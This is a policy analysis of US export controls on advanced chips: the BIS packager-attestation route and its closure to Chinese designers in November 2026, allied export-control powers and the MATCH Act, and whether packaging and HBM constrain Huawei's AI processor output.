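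The finished chips would still have been subject to the rule, because the packager would have had to overcome the presumption before shipping them. If the packager then found the count too high, the dies would at least be with a company the US government had vetted. However, the foundry would lose a chance to refuse a suspicious order before delivery. BIS could have kept that check by requiring a provisional attestation first and a final one after packaging.

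SIA also wanted BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI models. BIS was concerned that customers could combine small dies. Four dies with 9 billion transistors each would qualify for the exemption, but together they would have 36 billion. SIA anticipated this problem and suggested that the exemption could exclude chips with HBM or direct connections between dies. An exemption with that condition would have saved makers of ordinary processors some work without creating an obvious way around the limit.

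Another proposal was to exempt multi-project wafers, which several designers share to make prototypes cheaply. Each designer typically receives a few hundred dies. According to SIA, the risk of a customer turning them into a more powerful chip is low because the number of transistors on each die is fixed. But a packager can join several dies, which is what concerns BIS. The small quantity is a better argument for the exemption. SIA suggested a limit of 600 dies or 10 wafers for each customer on each production run. Six hundred dies would be 0.02 per cent of the nearly three million that TSMC may have made to Sophgo's design. A customer could place repeated orders, though, and a Chinese designer might use prototypes to perfect a chip before having it made in China.

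The request to exempt a foundry's own test chips raised fewer concerns. A foundry uses these chips to check a new process and may send them to a packager and get them back. Without an exemption, it could need an attestation for chips that no customer had ordered. SIA's suggested wording covered only chips that were solely for such tests and that the packager returned.

SIA also asked BIS to leave out dummy transistors, which have no function in the circuit. Designers add them to make the layout more even, which helps the foundry etch and polish the wafer uniformly. They don't affect the count when a company multiplies area by density, because that method ignores the design, but they could when it counts from the GDS file. For example, a 7-nanometre die of 350 square millimetres has 31.9 billion transistors by the first method. If the file shows 28 billion working transistors and 3 billion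 dummies, the die passes only if the company can ignore the dummies. BIS told companies to count "both active and passive" transistors, which might include dummies, but did not define either term.

The last objection concerned companies that only test chips. The regulation allowed them to apply for the approved packager list, and some of the first 24 companies on it, such as Ardentec and Doosan Tesna, are mainly testing companies. SIA argued that only the company assembling a package can verify which dies are inside, so BIS should accept attestations only from companies that do assembly. This change would have made the rule stricter. It fits BIS's own reasoning, which was partly that packagers could be trusted because they would know what was in the finished package.

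BIS expected the rule to impose a modest burden. Designers in the eligible countries provided the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so BIS thought most orders could proceed without a licence. It estimated that companies would file 375 more licence applications a year. It expected another 1,704 submissions, including reports and requests to join the lists, to take 385 hours in total. That is less than 14 minutes each, which seems too little for a submission that may require a foundry to investigate a customer's owners, managers and business partners.

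## How the approved-packager route was used and then closed to Chinese designers

For almost 22 months, a Chinese designer could order an advanced logic chip from a foreign foundry without a licence if the foundry or an approved packager attested that the chip had few enough transistors and no other restriction applied. On 19 November 2026, BIS stopped accepting these attestations for designers in China and many other countries. TSMC and Samsung reportedly halted some deliveries within days. Even a modest phone processor now needs a licence if a Chinese company designed it.

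### What the attestations allowed

Chinese companies appear to have relied on packagers' attestations for a range of chips. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* summarises a Financial Times report of 19 November 2026 that independent packagers verified that designs fell outside the US restrictions, after which the chips shipped without direct government approval. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Kunlun, Baidu's unit for data-centre chips. The summary does not state how many chips were involved or show that any of these companies' chips depended on an attestation.

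It describes the processors as high-performance, but the transistor limit kept them far below the best AI chips. At the density assumed earlier, a Chinese company's data-centre chip designed for a 7-nanometre process could have at most about 330 square millimetres of logic. A total processing performance of 1,600 on that area gives a performance density of about 4.9, which falls under 3A090.b in the October 2023 version. The foundry would have needed a licence for China anyway, so the designer had to keep total processing performance below 1,600.

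On a 16-nanometre process the logic could cover a larger area, and the score could approach 2,400. An article in National Law Review (2026) gives Nvidia's H100 a score of 15,832. An attestation could therefore have helped a Chinese designer obtain a data-centre chip with at most about 15 per cent of the H100's computing performance. The designer could still have linked many of these chips on circuit boards. TSMC had less freedom than Samsung to supply such chips if the Commerce Department's order of November 2024 was still in force.

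Designers in other countries used the attestations too. The South Korean article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) described the approved-packager option as a "fast track" through which chipmakers quickly processed orders from designers in third countries. According to the article, the US government cut the option back to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies abroad.

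### More time for designers in partner countries

Authorized designers, based in Taiwan or a partner country, did not need a transistor count. On 7 April 2026, BIS moved their deadline for seeking approval from 13 April to 31 December and left the other conditions unchanged.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) says the extension would give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to add 20 approved designers, which would bring the list to 53 if it still had its original 33 names.

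It is not entirely clear how long an applicant keeps its status. The January 2025 rule allowed 180 days from the application, but BIS's summary of the April rule can be read as allowing 180 days from the deadline. A designer that applies on the deadline, 31 December 2026, keeps its status until 29 June 2027 under either reading. A designer that applied on 1 September would lose it on 28 February 2027, four months earlier, if the period runs from the application. An early applicant would therefore have good reason to ask BIS which reading is correct.

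The extension also gave any front company among the authorized designers more than eight extra months before it had to submit to US government vetting.

### What BIS changed in November

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mainly concerns foreign data centres that provide computing power to Chinese companies. It also changes how foundries and packagers can overcome the presumption that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a. BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. For the January 2025 rule, companies had 15 days between publication and the compliance date.

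Foundries and packagers can no longer use a transistor count to overcome the presumption if the chip's designer is located in any of these places, or has an ultimate parent with its headquarters in one:

- a country in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5;
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

The EAR puts countries that raise national security concerns in group D:1 and those that raise missile technology concerns in group D:4. China is in both, and in D:5.

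According to a separate article in National Law Review (2026), a designer in one of these places generally has to be approved or authorized. The article advises foundries and packagers to check location and ownership separately, since the requirement affects a California design company with a Chinese parent as well as a Shenzhen company with an American one.

A company that designs chips in several countries is harder to classify. For example, an approved American designer might do most of the work on a chip at a subsidiary in Malaysia. If the American company counts as the designer, its datasheet is enough. If the subsidiary counts and BIS has not approved it, the foundry may need a licence. The rule exempts American-owned companies from its new licence requirement for shipments to the five named countries if exporters file monthly reports. That exemption depends on who receives or uses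 the chip, so it does not settle who counts as the designer.

BIS said the change would let the US government oversee companies from certain countries that want to use advanced chip production elsewhere. That explains the restrictions on Chinese designers better than those on designers in the five named countries. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* links BIS's choice of those countries to investigations into Nvidia servers that buyers ordered for one of them and then sent to China. Smuggling finished servers through a country does not show that its chip designers are fronts for Chinese companies. BIS might reply that a smuggling network that can set up a company to buy servers could also set one up to order chips.

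### A licence tied to the designer

BIS also added a licence requirement to section 744.23 of the EAR. A foundry or packager now needs a licence to ship an advanced-node chip classified under 3A090.a if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. The requirement applies to every destination, so it covers a shipment from TSMC to a packager elsewhere in Taiwan.

This provision seems to preserve part of an older requirement. BIS explained in a Federal Register correction (2025) that the EAR already required a licence to send 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world if the presumption applied to them. In November 2026, BIS narrowed that general requirement to certain country groups and the United Arab Emirates, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Without the new provision, a foundry might have had to presume that an unvetted designer's chip was controlled but could still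 have sent it to a Taiwanese packager without a licence.

A Chinese designer cannot solve the problem by having someone else take delivery. A separate part of section 744.23 restricts the supply of controlled chips "for" companies based in China or another D:5 country. Holland & Knight notes that, in BIS's view, this has always included chips that such a company buys indirectly. So if a distributor in Japan orders a controlled chip on behalf of a Chinese company, the foundry may need a licence even though the chip is going to Japan.

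### The same phone chip from four designers

Suppose TSMC makes a phone processor of 100 square millimetres, with 200 million transistors per square millimetre, and ASE packages it in Taiwan. The processor has 20 billion transistors and no HBM. If it performs 45 trillion 8-bit operations a second, its total processing performance is 360, less than a quarter of the lowest threshold in 3A090.

The table shows whether the presumption makes a licence necessary for an independent designer that is not on BIS's approved list, assuming no other restriction applies.

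| Designer's location | 31 January 2025 to 18 November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | No licence if ASE attests to 20 billion transistors | Licence needed |
| Singapore | No licence if ASE attests to 20 billion transistors | Licence needed unless BIS approves the designer |
| Israel | No licence if ASE attests to 20 billion transistors | Unclear; possibly a licence unless BIS approves the designer |
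| Taiwan | No licence if the designer supplies a datasheet or ASE attests | No licence if the designer is authorized and supplies a datasheet |

The Chinese designer cannot overcome the presumption, because companies based in China are ineligible for approved or authorized status and BIS no longer accepts ASE's count. TSMC therefore has to treat the processor as a controlled data-centre chip, even if everyone involved knows it will go into a phone. The designer can still explain the chip's purpose and performance in the licence application.

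A Chinese phone maker can avoid this by buying a processor that someone else designed. BIS has approved both Qualcomm and MediaTek, so a foundry can rely on their datasheets for an equally powerful phone chip. Xiaomi could buy a MediaTek processor without the presumption requiring the foundry to get a licence, but TSMC would need one to make a similar processor that Xiaomi designed itself. The rule therefore burdens China's chip designers more than its phone makers.

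The Singaporean designer is in a better position than the Chinese one because it can apply for approval. However, Singapore is not in an eligible country group, so the designer cannot get authorized status while it waits, and its foundry would need a licence. A small company with one product might lose customers during the delay even if BIS eventually approved it.

Israel is the hardest case because it has long been in both Country Group D:4 and Country Group A:6. National Law Review lists D:4 without an exception, which suggests that BIS would no longer accept a transistor count for an Israeli design. But BIS's summary says the change affects designers in places that need a licence for advanced AI chips, and A&O Shearman explains that the licence requirement for the D groups excludes countries also in A:5 or A:6. If the same exclusion applies to designers, ASE's attestation would still suffice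 for the Israeli phone chip.

Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli advanced-chip designers that BIS has not yet approved, because they cannot become authorized. The firm is clearly right about chips above the transistor limit, since no attestation could remove the presumption. For smaller chips, whether it is right depends on which reading of the country groups is correct.

Little changes immediately for the Taiwanese designer. It can use its datasheet, but must apply for approval by 31 December 2026 to keep its authorized status. If the designer had a parent in China, the foundry would need a licence.

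If the processor measured 200 square millimetres, it would have 40 billion transistors, and ASE's attestation would not have helped even before November. The foundry would have needed a licence for the Chinese, Singaporean and Israeli designs but could have relied on the Taiwanese designer's datasheet, and the new rule does not change this. Closing the packager option therefore affects only packages below the transistor limits, which BIS in January 2025 considered very unlikely to be advanced AI chips.

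Licence applications let US officials examine the designer, the chip and the quantity before the foundry ships, rather than rely on a packager's assurances. But a front company in Taiwan can still present itself as an authorized designer until the application deadline, while one in Singapore now needs BIS's approval.

### The shipments TSMC and Samsung held

The Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung told Chinese customers they would pause some deliveries while they applied for licences. The report covers phone chips as well as AI chips. Asianet Newsable notes that the Financial Times report does not establish that Samsung suspended shipments to ByteDance or Baidu's Kunlun.

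Reuters reported a similar change at TSMC the next day. Its story, carried by The Straits Times as *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), says, based on unnamed sources, that TSMC will halt some orders for chips made on 16-nanometre or finer processes unless the customers get US licences. TSMC said only that it was aware of the new rules and would comply where they applied.

Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had also held shipments to designers outside China. The Vanguard USA (2026) notes that TSMC had not confirmed the pause and that Tom's Hardware, which relayed the report, did not say how many shipments were held or for how long. The claim is plausible because foundries had only three days to recheck their customers' locations and owners. Deliveries to a German designer without a Chinese parent should be able to resume after a successful check. A Singaporean designer may have to wait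 for approval or a licence, and a Chinese one needs a licence.

Foundries have had to apply the presumption to ordinary processors since January 2025. The November rule makes it harder to overcome, and in many cases requires waiting for the US government where a packager's attestation used to be enough. Nikkei's unnamed source said the rule reached "far beyond only chips for data centers" and would hurt start-ups in many Asian countries. Tom's Hardware took this to mean that BIS had extended the controls from AI chips to everything made on 16-nanometre or finer processes, but the presumption already covered ordinary processors.

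BIS lets shipments already on their way continue under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days of publication, by 19 December 2026, according to A&O Shearman. Finished phone processors on a plane from Taipei to Shenzhen on 19 November could qualify. Dies waiting at ASE probably could not, because TSMC's delivery of the dies was already complete and ASE had not yet shipped the finished chips. Foundries and packagers can therefore be left with chips that they began making before the rule changed and can no longer deliver.

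An industry insider told the Financial Times that the United States would probably approve licences for consumer phone chips, but that the process could delay manufacturing considerably. A&O Shearman says that BIS reviews some lower-performance advanced computing chips for China case by case and presumes denial for the rest. However, that policy is for the licence requirement based on destination, and may not apply to the new requirement based on the designer. An applicant with an ordinary phone processor would want BIS to judge the chip on its actual performance rather than presume it is a powerful data-centre chip.

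The Straits Times says designers without a licence will mostly be limited to older 28- and 40-nanometre processes and will be unable to use HBM or advanced packaging. The limit on processes follows from the presumption, which does not cover planar logic older than 16/14 nanometres. But the presumption does not prohibit advanced packaging for those older dies, so TSMC may be applying a stricter policy than this part of the law requires, or responding to other restrictions, such as the separate controls on HBM. Moving a phone processor from a 5-nanometre process to a 28-nanometre one would require a new design, and the new chip would be slower and use more power.

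Chinese designers could instead turn to SMIC, but the Financial Times reports capacity constraints there. Foreign manufacturers also stand to lose business, and concern was reported that the rule would hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packagers. A packager's approved status is less useful to customers in China or Singapore now that the packager's transistor count no longer removes the need for a licence. The list remains useful for small chips from designers that cannot become authorized but are outside the restricted groups, such as a company in the Philippines.

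BIS can still revise the rule and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises affected companies to consider raising their concerns directly or through trade associations. SIA's earlier proposal to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors would now matter more, because it could spare Chinese designers' simple television and car chips. To exempt the 20-billion-transistor phone processor as well, BIS would need a higher limit or a test based on the chip's performance and use.

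## What Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan control

Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan can all require licences for packaging machines, but they have fewer ways than the United States to restrict one Chinese company or a machine built in another country. When BIS extended its equipment controls to foreign-made machines in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan.

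In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would give allies a deadline to match US controls, after which the United States would impose its controls on their companies. The original House and Senate bills name tools for making through-silicon vias (TSVs). They do not name bonders, but they would block sales of almost any machine to certain Chinese factories. Neither bill had become law by late November 2026.

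### Legal powers

Most allied export controls grew out of international agreements to stop the spread of weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, adds items only by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block an addition. Allen and Goldston (2025) write in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that adding an item can take up to three years. The arrangement also rules out controls aimed at a single country.

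Governments can act faster on their own. The Netherlands added chipmaking machines to its controls under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets member states require export licenses for unlisted goods on public security grounds. Japan did the same under a 1949 foreign trade law. Both countries could therefore control bonders without an international agreement. The allies' other powers are weaker, as the table shows.

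| US control | What it can do to the sale of a bonder | Allied equivalent in March 2025, according to Allen and Goldston |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | Require a licence for a type of machine | All four governments have one |
| Entity List | Require a licence for one named buyer | None in the Netherlands; more limited powers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| End-use control | Require a licence because the buyer makes advanced chips | Only for weapons and certain military uses |
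| Control on US persons | Stop a citizen from servicing the machine | Only for work linked to weapons of mass destruction |
| Foreign direct product rule | Require a licence for a machine made in another country | Nothing comparable |

If the Dutch government wanted to stop SMIC from buying a bonder that was not on any control list, it could add that type of machine to its own list, but Dutch exporters would then need a licence for other customers too. To restrict SMIC alone, it would have to rely on EU sanctions, which require the agreement of every member state. The EU's end-use controls would apply only if the sale involved weapons or another restricted use.

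Without a foreign direct product rule, a country's companies may be able to avoid its export controls by moving production abroad. In July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on certain chemicals sold to South Korean chipmakers. Allen and Goldston cite a World Bank analysis that found Japanese firms had moved production of the chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea. A toolmaker could try the same with a new factory in Malaysia. Its home government could still require a licence to send the designs there, but only if its control list covered the technology as well as the machine.

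In March 2025, Allen and Goldston knew of no ally that had publicly restricted exports to Chinese AI and chip companies by name. Later that year, Taiwan began requiring licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC, which the United States had already listed. Like the US listings, Taiwan's control can miss orders placed through another company. TSMC's customer in the Sophgo case was not Huawei, so a licence requirement for Huawei would have caught the order only if someone had discovered where the dies were going.

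### What the national lists cover

Dutch controls on advanced chipmaking machines took effect in September 2023. The government extended them to less advanced lithography machines a year later. In January 2025 it announced further controls, effective that April, on measuring and testing equipment and on optimisation software used to produce advanced chips.

The phrase "testing equipment" does not show that the Netherlands controls back-end testing, because it may refer to machines that inspect wafers during fabrication rather than those that check finished processors. The additions that Allen and Goldston describe do not include bonders, Besi's main concern. A Dutch exporter would have to compare its machine with the technical limits in the regulation's annex to be certain that it needed no licence.

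Dutch policy is also neutral between countries. The government considers each application on its merits, including the buyer and destination, and does not presume that it will deny exports to China. Requiring a licence for a bonder might therefore delay a sale without preventing it.

Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Reuters reported that Japan would not presume that licence applications should be denied. An entry on a control list may apply to a packaging machine without mentioning packaging. For example, a general entry for etching machines in the October 2023 US rules could cover some etchers used to make through-silicon vias (TSVs). A Japanese toolmaker would therefore have to check its own machine against Japan's entries.

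South Korea and Taiwan can likewise control equipment that is not on the Wassenaar lists. Taiwan is not a Wassenaar member but copies the agreed items into its own list. Allen and Goldston write that allies generally have no China-wide controls on advanced chips, but that Taiwan is a partial exception.

These descriptions show that all four governments could control bonders, equipment for making HBM and packaging know-how, but not whether any of them does. That depends on the technical wording of each list, which governments can amend.

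Germany and Austria also matter because SUSS, based in Germany, and EV Group, based in Austria, make wafer bonders. As EU members, both countries can add machines to their national lists under Article 9, and Germany has already used this power for other emerging technologies. The bonder maker ASMPT is headquartered in Singapore, outside the EU system, so a Dutch or German control would not automatically apply to it.

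### Laws that protect know-how

A bonder is of limited use without a working process. SK hynix, for instance, has to know how much heat and pressure to apply, which materials to use and how to stop thin memory dies from warping. Governments can restrict the transfer of this knowledge through laws meant to protect domestic industry, even if they let toolmakers export the bonder.

South Korea has often used its law on protecting industrial technology to stop companies from transferring technology to mainland China, according to an SIA report cited by Allen and Goldston. It did this to keep Korean companies competitive, even when the technology had no direct link to weapons. Taiwan has regulations that restrict its citizens and companies from supporting China's chip industry.

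South Korea maintains a list of national core technologies, and Taiwan has a similar list. A company that wanted to share a packaging process would need to check whether the country's current list included it, and at what level of performance. South Korea has used its law against chip companies, but the law may not cover every packaging process.

The distinction between controlling know-how and controlling equipment matters most for HBM. If the South Korean government barred SK hynix from sharing its stacking process with a Chinese company, that would not stop Hanmi from selling the company a bonder. The company would have to develop its own process, which could take time and waste a lot of memory. A control on bonders would not stop an experienced engineer from explaining how to use one that the company already owned.

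In 2023 the Netherlands also introduced screening of some investments and takeovers in its chip industry to protect technology, and considered screening foreign doctoral students in technical fields. These measures could affect who acquires a toolmaker or works in a Dutch laboratory, but they do not restrict equipment sales.

### Which machines the United States exempted

Suri (2026), in *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, explains that the December 2024 exemption was for countries that could impose such controls themselves. BIS listed 33 of them. An exempt country therefore might not control every machine the US rule covers.

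The next table assumes that a company ships a machine from its home country, that the machine contains a chip made with American tools, and that no other US restriction applies. It uses the December 2024 version of the US rules and leaves out licences that the company's own government may require.

| Company's home | TSV etcher in 3B001, sold to an unlisted Chinese packager | Bonder in 3B991, sold to the same packager | Bonder in 3B991, sold to a Footnote 5 fab |
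|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No US licence | No US licence | No US licence |
| Japan | No US licence | No US licence | No US licence |
| South Korea | US licence needed | No US licence | No US licence |
| Taiwan | US licence needed | No US licence | Probably needs a US licence |

BIS does not restrict ordinary sales of bonders to Chinese packagers, so the exemption makes no difference to those sales. It makes a large difference for TSV etchers, because a Japanese toolmaker needs only whatever licence Japan requires, whereas a South Korean competitor needs one from BIS. South Korea could remove this disadvantage by adopting an equivalent control.

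Taiwan's position is less certain when the buyer is a Footnote 5 fab. A Taiwanese bonder maker seems to need a licence, as a Malaysian one does, because Taiwan, unlike South Korea, is not in Country Group A:5.

### How the MATCH Act would work

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the U.S. House version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* on 2 April 2026. The bill would give US agencies 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese factories it covers, and would require them to start negotiating with allied governments immediately. After 150 days, the agencies would have to tell Congress which allies had not adopted matching controls. They could extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days.

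If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own controls to the ally's exports. It could do this directly or by restricting American components in the machines. BIS could lift the controls once the ally acted, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules.

The bill would cover all tools for etching TSVs or depositing material in them, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", including TSV etchers slightly too slow to be covered by the December 2024 US entry. It would also cover any equipment that already needs a licence for China, and presumptively everything in 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993.

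The bill does not name bonders, but the agencies could add one if they found that no Chinese company or other producer in a country of concern made a comparable machine in high volume. The bill also does not define "semiconductor manufacturing equipment", so a bonder maker might argue that the phrase covers only front-end equipment.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) makes the volume test more precise by requiring enough domestic production to meet 75 per cent of current demand from countries of concern. If buyers in those countries wanted 100 hybrid bonders a year and Chinese companies could make 60 of comparable quality, the agencies could put hybrid bonders on the list, provided that they count as chipmaking equipment. The agencies could not list them if Chinese companies could make 80.

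The other test concerns the buyer. Under the original House bill, an ally would have to refuse licences for any item going to a covered factory that the United States could bring under the EAR. Those items include foreign machines containing chips presumed to have been made with American technology, so a Dutch bonder or a Japanese moulding machine would almost certainly qualify.

Covered factories include those that make advanced-node chips and those linked to SMIC, Huawei, several other chipmakers or any Chinese toolmaker. A joint venture or joint development agreement counts as a link. A Chinese packager could therefore be covered because it had developed a bonder with a Chinese toolmaker, even if the packager made no chips and was not on the Entity List.

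Later that month, Baumgartner proposed a narrower version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It no longer names TSV tools but still covers those in 3B001. A slower TSV etcher would no longer be covered automatically, and the amendment also drops most of 3B993. Allies would have 240 days to act, with a possible 60-day extension. License applications would face a presumption of denial, whereas the original bill required denial.

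The substitute also drops the links through joint ventures and development agreements. The table shows how this would affect a Dutch bonder if the Netherlands did not adopt matching controls.

| Chinese buyer | House bill as introduced | April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A packaging line owned by SMIC | Blocked | Blocked |
| A packager that SMIC once controlled | Blocked | Not blocked because of past control alone |
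| An independent packager developing a bonder with a Chinese toolmaker | Blocked | Not blocked because of the agreement alone |
| An independent packager with no such links | Blocked only if the agencies list bonders | Blocked only if the agencies list bonders |

The substitute could still cover a plant that stacks HBM if the stacks counted as advanced-node memory. It relies on the EAR's definition of an advanced-node chip but does not repeat the packaging exclusion from BIS's end-use control. A plant that only packaged finished 7-nanometre logic dies would be a harder case, because its owner and BIS could disagree over whether packaging was "production" of the chips.

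Foreign-owned plants in China also benefit from a small change in wording. The original bill exempts existing "fabrication" facilities owned by companies from outside the countries of concern, which might not help a foreign-owned packaging plant because it does not fabricate anything. The substitute exempts existing "manufacturing" facilities, a term that fits packaging much better.

### The bill in Congress

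The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The approved wording may differ from the substitute that Baumgartner proposed. The Senate referred its version to the Banking Committee.

In June, Baumgartner also tried to attach the MATCH Act to a larger bill by offering the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). If enacted, the amendment would keep the 240-day deadline but require US agencies to consult allies when choosing which equipment to cover. It would also let the agencies keep some of their reports to Congress confidential. These changes might make it easier for an ally worried about Chinese retaliation to cooperate.

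The push in 2026 has come more from Congress than from the administration. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says the Trump administration is reluctant to tighten controls and considered loosening some. Suri adds that the Biden administration pressed allies hard but did not achieve full alignment. He expects even Republicans who favour a tougher China policy to hesitate before overriding the White House. The Senate bill is meant to make this easier by describing a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives as the best way to align controls.

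### The case for forcing alignment, and the objections

Supporters argue that allied companies are undermining US controls. ChinaTalk explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service advanced machines in Chinese fabs, while American toolmakers cannot. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that lawmakers worry Chinese companies buy equipment for older factories and then move it to advanced ones. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said of the machines and parts the bill covers, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips".

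Mast's claim is about chipmaking machines and is weaker when applied to packaging. American companies can generally still sell bonders to unlisted Chinese packagers and service those machines, so they are at a disadvantage to allied bonder makers mainly when the customer is a Footnote 5 fab.

The main objections also concern fabrication. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon, which make lithography machines, as the bill's primary targets. Suri estimates that ASML could lose up to $8 billion in revenue from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the possible loss at up to $9 billion. Neither estimate covers losses at Besi, Hanmi or DISCO.

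Allied governments object to the method as well as the cost. Countries agree to Wassenaar controls voluntarily, but the MATCH Act would force them to restrict some of their most important companies. Suri warns that China could retaliate against the allies and that the dispute could strain US-Dutch relations. The Dutch government was still resisting the proposal on 27 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026).

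The deadline could also encourage the purchases that the bill is meant to stop. Japan and the Netherlands announced their first controls in March 2023, but Japan began enforcing them only in July and the Netherlands in September. Allen and Goldston cite a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Chinese packagers would have about five months to stockpile TSV tools under the original MATCH Act and about eight under the April substitute, or longer if US agencies extended the deadline. Before extending it, the agencies would have to report on their efforts to prevent stockpiling.

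A foreign toolmaker might try to escape the controls by removing American parts from its machines. Suri thinks this would be extremely difficult for ASML. A bonder is simpler than a lithography machine, but besides replacing any American motors or software, its maker would need controller chips from factories that used no American technology, which would be hard to find.

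## Whether China's AI chips depend on packaging that others can withhold

A chokepoint is an input that a country needs, can get from only a few foreign suppliers, and cannot soon replace. In 2018 S&T Daily, a Chinese government newspaper, listed 35 such technologies. Eight concerned the design or manufacture of advanced chips, according to Defense One's *China's chip chokepoints*, which suggests that dicing, assembly and testing may also contain overlooked chokepoints. The MATCH Act's test of whether China can make a comparable machine follows similar reasoning.

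The argument that packaging is an effective next chokepoint has five premises:

1. China needs advanced packaging for its AI chips.
2. Foreign suppliers dominate a necessary part of it.
3. China cannot replace those suppliers soon.
4. The United States and its allies could enforce a control.
5. The gain from the control would exceed the cost.

There is good evidence that China's AI chips need advanced packaging, but the bottleneck is currently making HBM rather than joining finished stacks to processors. The extent of foreign suppliers' dominance varies greatly between types of machine.

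### How Huawei combines dies and memory

Huawei's leading AI processor of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each and eight stacks of HBM. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. In a 2026 study of Huawei's production, the research institute Epoch AI suggests that Huawei chose smaller dies because it now relies more on SMIC, whose less mature process makes large dies expensive. At a defect rate that would spoil 30 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies, about 35 per cent of the 950's dies would work, compared with 18 per cent of the 910C's. Huawei has to join two of the smaller dies in one package, because a processor with only one would have half the logic.

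The 950 comes in two versions. The 950DT's memory transfers 4 terabytes a second, and the 950PR's transfers 1.6. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory resembles LPDDR, a cheaper type common in phones. Huawei intends the 950PR for the stage in which a language model processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but less bandwidth than generating the answer. Huawei can therefore do without HBM for some work, though even the 950PR has two logic dies in one package.

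Packaging becomes more important later in Huawei's plans. The company aims to double performance with each of the next two generations, reaching four times the 950's performance in late 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC to fit only 20 per cent more transistors on each square millimetre over the same period. If performance rose in proportion to the number of transistors, Huawei would need about 3.3 times as much logic area in each processor. It could add that area with larger dies, more dies or both, but larger dies would again lower yields.

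### What limits production

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) found that HBM, rather than logic dies, was likely to limit Huawei's output of AI processors. It estimated that China had obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and that these would run out around the end of 2025. It expected CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for another 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. With enough HBM, it estimated, Huawei could make over 5 million.

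One of their figures for logic dies looks too high. They wrote that SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies a month from at most 20,000 wafers, but a wafer has room for only about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so even with no defects the total would be 1.6 million a month. *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, from Tom's Hardware, gives a more plausible figure of several million chips a year from the same number of wafers. That would still be many times what CXMT's memory could support.

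Later work also found that dies were plentiful. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, concluded from China's stock of older lithography machines that the country could almost certainly print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. They expected Huawei to package these into AI processors. Huawei's own plans seem to have been more modest. Bloomberg's unnamed sources, relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025), said the company planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. The 910Cs alone would use 1.2 million of those dies.

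Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is much higher, at 1.5 million processors. It added up how many processors each source of memory could supply:

| Processor | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

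The two studies nearly agree on how many processors Chinese HBM could support, although they assume different processor models. They differ mainly because Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models and left it out of their forecast. Huawei seems to have been willing to accept lower bandwidth, so it could increase its output in 2026, when Patel and colleagues had expected a fall.

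Neither study measures packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates how many processors the available memory could supply and assumes that Huawei's partners can package them, so its estimate cannot rule out a packaging shortage. The match between Epoch AI's total and Huawei's own expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal, is weaker evidence than it seems because half of Epoch AI's total comes from another report of Huawei's plans.

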